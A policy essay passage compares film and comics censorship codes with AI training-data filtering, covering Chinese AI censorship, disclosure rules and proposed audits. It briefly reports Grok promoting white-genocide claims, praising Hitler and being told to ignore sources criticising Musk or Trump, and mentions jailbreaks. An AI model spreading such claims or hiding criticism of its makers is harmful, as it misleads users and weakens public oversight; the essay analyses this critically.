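Article 15 of Germany's 1932 film quota law let the government refuse imports from any studio that distributed an anti-German film anywhere in the world. Studios that wanted to sell films in Germany therefore had to consider German objections to films they released in other countries. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, used the article against Warner Bros. over *Captured!* (1933), in which German guards mistreat prisoners of war. Georg Gyssling, the German consul in Los Angeles and a Nazi Party member, watched the studios' films and told them what he objected to.

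Two books published in 2013 disagree about how much power Gyssling had. Ben Urwand argues in *The Collaboration* that the studios followed Gyssling's instructions in return for access to the German market. Thomas Doherty, in *Hollywood and Hitler, 1933–1939*, calls Gyssling's interventions "meddling" and thinks Breen held the real power to censor. Both agree that the studios avoided attacking the Nazis for most of the 1930s, largely for commercial reasons.

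The two historians also disagree about *The Mad Dog of Europe*, a film about Hitler that Al Rosen tried to produce from 1933. Urwand thinks Gyssling probably threatened to have all American films banned from Germany, though he admits this is uncertain. Doherty points to a ruling by Breen, who called the project propaganda and warned that people would accuse the industry's many Jews of using films for their own purposes. Doherty's account is safer because Breen's ruling is on record.

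In *Hollywood and Hitler, 1933-1939; The Collaboration*, a review of both books, Pogorelskin finds further problems with Urwand's dates. Urwand writes that Gyssling personally expelled Warner Bros. from Germany in June 1933, but Gyssling had only just arrived in Los Angeles as consul. Goebbels issued the expulsion decree in January 1934, and German consuls did not report to his ministry until 1936.

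*Hollywood, Hitler and Harvard*, in The Nation, recounts other harsh criticism of Urwand. Richard Evans, a leading historian of Nazi Germany, defended him and said the critics' objections were either vague or minor. The article adds two facts that make Gyssling look less important. Breen sometimes acted on Gyssling's letters but more often cut anti-Nazi material on his own initiative, citing the Code's rule that films must represent all nations fairly. Leading American Jewish organisations had also asked the studios not to make films that might lead people to blame Jews for starting another war.

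If Doherty is right, a foreign government can get much of what it wants without controlling anyone. Breen's office already collected foreign objections as a service to the studios. According to the Flinders history, his letters after 1934 became less clear about whether he was applying the Code, predicting what a foreign censor would do or protecting the industry from controversy. A studio could easily mistake a German preference for a moral rule. The studios' behaviour changed as the Nazis closed one market after another to American films, which left the studios with less to lose.

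China now offers a much larger market on similar terms. *Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing*, a 2020 report by the free-expression group PEN America, examines how China's censors influence American filmmaking, and Radio Free Asia's *Hollywood Censors Films for Content 'Offensive' to China* summarises its findings. Studios often change even the versions shown to American audiences, and some have invited Chinese censors to the set for advice. Like the studios of the 1930s, they are mostly trying to avoid trouble.

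### Film ratings and the raters' habits

The age ratings that replaced the Production Code in 1968 also come from an office of the studios' association. A panel of parents watches each film and votes. Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or Not PG* reported that the panel then had eight members and that, according to the association, none had previously worked in film.

In *The Ratings Game*, Waguespack and Sorenson (2011) compared the ratings with scores from Kids-in-Mind, a website that records the sex, violence and bad language in each film. Among films with similar content, those from the association's members got more lenient ratings than those from independent distributors. Films with well-connected producers and directors also got more lenient ratings, while films by directors known for R-rated work got stricter ones.

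In the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood's Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010), Sorenson gave the example of a film with moderate sex and violence, which might be twice as likely to get an R if an independent company distributed it. In the sample, films rated PG or PG-13 earned 76 percent more than those rated R. Other differences between the films must explain some of that gap, but a distributor has an obvious reason to want the milder rating.

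This pattern could arise without anyone bribing or threatening the raters. They may be a little star-struck, or expect more of the same from a director whose last three films were rated R. Studios may also pressure them. A less sinister explanation is that experienced studios know exactly which shots to trim, and a website's content score would miss many of these details. The study can't separate these explanations, but in each case independent companies are at a disadvantage.

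Appeals probably do little to correct this. CARA, the office that issues the ratings, says it rates 500 to 600 films a year and usually gets fewer than five appeals. People from the film industry hear the appeals, and they can change a rating only if two-thirds of them agree that it was "clearly erroneous".

A regulator's private beliefs can also affect their decisions. Nyberg gives three conflicting accounts of Gaines's last fight with the Comics Code office. In one, from Gaines's business manager, Murphy rejected EC's story because it was about robots, and his religion taught that only humans could think. The account may be wrong, but a similar belief could easily influence someone who decides which stories about thinking machines an AI should train on.

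### Whether the codes kept the state out

The best defence of these arrangements is that government censors would have been worse. Almost every state legislature considered a film censorship bill in the early 1920s. The association that the studios founded in 1922 stopped state censorship from spreading, but it did not get rid of any existing boards, so in practice filmmakers had to satisfy both the Code and the official censors.

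The comics publishers were less successful. Early in 1955 Murphy and Goldwater asked New York's legislators to wait until the new code had a fair trial. The legislators refused, and in May the governor signed a law under which anyone who published a comic devoted to crime or horror could be imprisoned for a year. By July about a dozen states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale. Similar bills had failed in nine other states, where the code may have helped defeat them.

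Publishers could challenge a government ban in court, and courts found Los Angeles County's attempt to ban crime and horror comics unconstitutional. Nyberg notes, however, that there is little legal recourse against a private code. Gaines could have sued the state of New York, but suing wholesalers for declining to carry his comics would have been much harder. If developers tried to avoid legislation by agreeing among themselves on what to filter, their users would have similarly little recourse.

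### Who could capture a training filter

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the methods developers use to make models safe work equally well for censorship. A filter that removes instructions for making bombs can just as easily remove accounts of a massacre. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. They still want alignment research to continue, because unsafe models do serious harm.

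Their clearest example is China. Since August 2023 its rules have required the output of AI services to reflect "socialist core values" and have forbidden content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that companies begin by filtering their training data and building a list of forbidden keywords. The regulator reportedly also wants between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, has been building a "mainstream values corpus" for developers to train on.

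China's influence on training data extends well beyond Chinese companies. Researchers have found that Western models also give censored answers when a user writes in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text has passed through China's censors. The developers never adopted a Chinese rule and may not know that one has shaped their models. A government that controls what people publish in a language can influence every model trained on that language, whereas German censors in the 1930s had to persuade a studio to cut each scene.

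The example also shows the limits of filtering training data for this purpose. Reporters from the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Whatever its developer had removed from the corpus, the model could evidently still produce the criticism, and the company relied on a second filter to hide it.

The main American examples involve changes much cheaper than retraining. Ball and Hackemann say the Trump administration has pressed companies to change their models, for instance by removing instructions about diversity and inclusion. An executive order of July 2025 added a financial incentive by requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else, but Hollywood's experience suggests they may not bother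 to make two versions.

Elon Musk has publicly promised to fix answers he disliked from Grok, the model made by his company xAI. Its tone then changed, and in 2025 it began bringing up claims of a white genocide in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann treat this as deliberate promotion of Musk's politics, whereas xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. After a later instruction encouraged Grok to be more "politically incorrect", the model praised Hitler. Each change took a few lines of text, and users noticed the results almost immediately.

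Someone who wants to control a model's answers will usually find a system prompt easier and cheaper than a corpus filter, but a filter is harder to notice and undo. A user who gets a refusal can tell that there is something to hide, whereas a model that has never seen a subject just seems ignorant. Ball and Hackemann mention the view that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, are a kind of insurance against censorship. Jailbreaks don't protect against filtering, because no prompt can make a model recall what it never learned. Musk has also shown interest in this approach, saying in June 2025 that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result.

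Developers also have an interest in how their models describe them. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said that an employee had added this without permission, and the company removed it. A corpus filter could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Tice and colleagues' blocklist included the names of AI companies, so it removed reports of lawsuits against them as well as their press releases. Tice's team did this for an experiment, but a commercial developer that copied the list could give the same scientific reason, and its training data would then contain very little criticism of the company.

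This worry is strongest for filters that seem necessary to prevent self-fulfilling misalignment. Text arguing that AI is dangerous often also argues that governments should restrict AI companies. A developer could sincerely believe that removing this text makes a model safer and still benefit from a model that rarely mentions such restrictions.

### No corpus is neutral

One reply is that developers already choose what their models train on. They remove duplicates, personal information, adult websites and pages that a classifier scores as low in quality. These choices also introduce biases, and filtering left some dialects and subjects out of C4, for example. A developer that refused to filter depictions of AI would keep whatever mix the internet supplied, including a great deal of pulp science fiction.

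Every corpus reflects somebody's choices, so filtering does not corrupt an otherwise neutral source. But that does not make all filters equally acceptable. Unlike a rule against duplicates, a rule against criticism of AI companies has an obvious political beneficiary. Because every corpus depends on such choices, users have more reason to ask who made them.

Ball and Hackemann propose variety as the answer to the lack of a neutral model. Readers can compare newspapers, and users could compare models if enough independent ones existed. This would help against a single developer's bias, unless all the developers used the same blocklist, but it would help less against a government that could block access to other models. In 2023, China blocked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets.

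### What developers have to disclose

Users can compare models better if they know what went into them. Developers of most commercial models keep their datasets and much of their method private. Some open projects disclose far more. For example, Ettinger and colleagues described each stage of filtering for Olmo 3 in detail, and anyone can examine the data.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers use the European Commission's template to list their main sources of data, including the websites that supplied the most text, and to describe the measures they took to keep out illegal content. The template doesn't require them to list the lawful text they removed, so a company could delete every story about a dangerous AI and complete the form truthfully without mentioning it.

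Regulators can find out more, because the Act makes most developers keep technical documentation on how they curated their data, including by filtering, and hand it over on request. Ball and Hackemann suggest building on these duties by giving independent auditors access. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gets closer to what the public would need, because developers must say whether they cleaned or modified their datasets and why. But they only have to give a high-level summary, and a phrase such as "to improve quality and safety" would cover almost any change.

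### Safeguards

The history of the codes suggests several protections that a developer could adopt without waiting for a law, starting with publishing its filter's criteria and the names of the people who chose them. Hollywood kept the Catholic role in the Code secret, and the Comics Code's last set of detailed guidelines was also confidential, so outsiders could not tell whose standards they were. A developer has good reason to keep some details private when a filter covers security measures, as in Westover's proposal, but it can still announce that the filter exists and describe its subject.

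Published criteria are not enough, because a fair rule can be applied unfairly. Waguespack and Sorenson could detect the bias in film ratings only because a website with no stake in the outcome had scored the same films. An auditor could do something similar with a random sample of the documents a filter removed and another of those it kept. If, for example, the filter removed 60 percent of the articles criticising its developer but only 20 percent of those praising it, the developer would have to explain the difference. The auditor could find a gap that large with a few thousand documents, without seeing the rest of the corpus.

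An audit of this kind depends on the developer's cooperation, so it doesn't help if the developer or its government is the problem. For such cases, Ball and Hackemann want standard tests that outsiders can run on any model to measure political bias and missing information. Existing tests mostly cover one country or a narrow range of subjects. Filtering is especially hard to detect from outside because a small model may lack information simply due to its size, so testers would have to compare it with other models of similar size.

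A developer should also state in advance what a filter is supposed to change, and remove the filter if tests show no improvement. The film and comics codes ran for decades without anyone having to show that audiences behaved better. Satisfaction with a system is a poor substitute for evidence that it works. CARA's *American Parents Views on Movie Ratings 2025* (2026) reports a survey of what parents think of the rating system. Their opinions are useful to know, but we can't tell from them whether the ratings help children or treat independent films fairly. A developer could test a filter by comparing how often models trained with and without it take misaligned actions after post-training.

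Appeals are harder to arrange. A studio knew when Breen had refused its film, but an author can't tell when a blocklist has removed an essay. With billions of documents, a developer couldn't hear each case anyway, but it could hear complaints about whole categories. For instance, historians of technology might ask it to restore news reports about AI, or safety researchers might ask for papers on deception. Most of the people who decide these appeals should come from outside the company, whereas industry boards heard appeals under the Production Code and still hear them about film ratings.

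Finally, a filter should expire unless someone makes a new case for keeping it. The Comics Code's ban on horror lasted from 1954 to 1971, long after the panic that produced it. Developers can review their filters each time they pretrain a new model, but it is easier to reuse an old filter, as C4's developers did with a search engine's word list.
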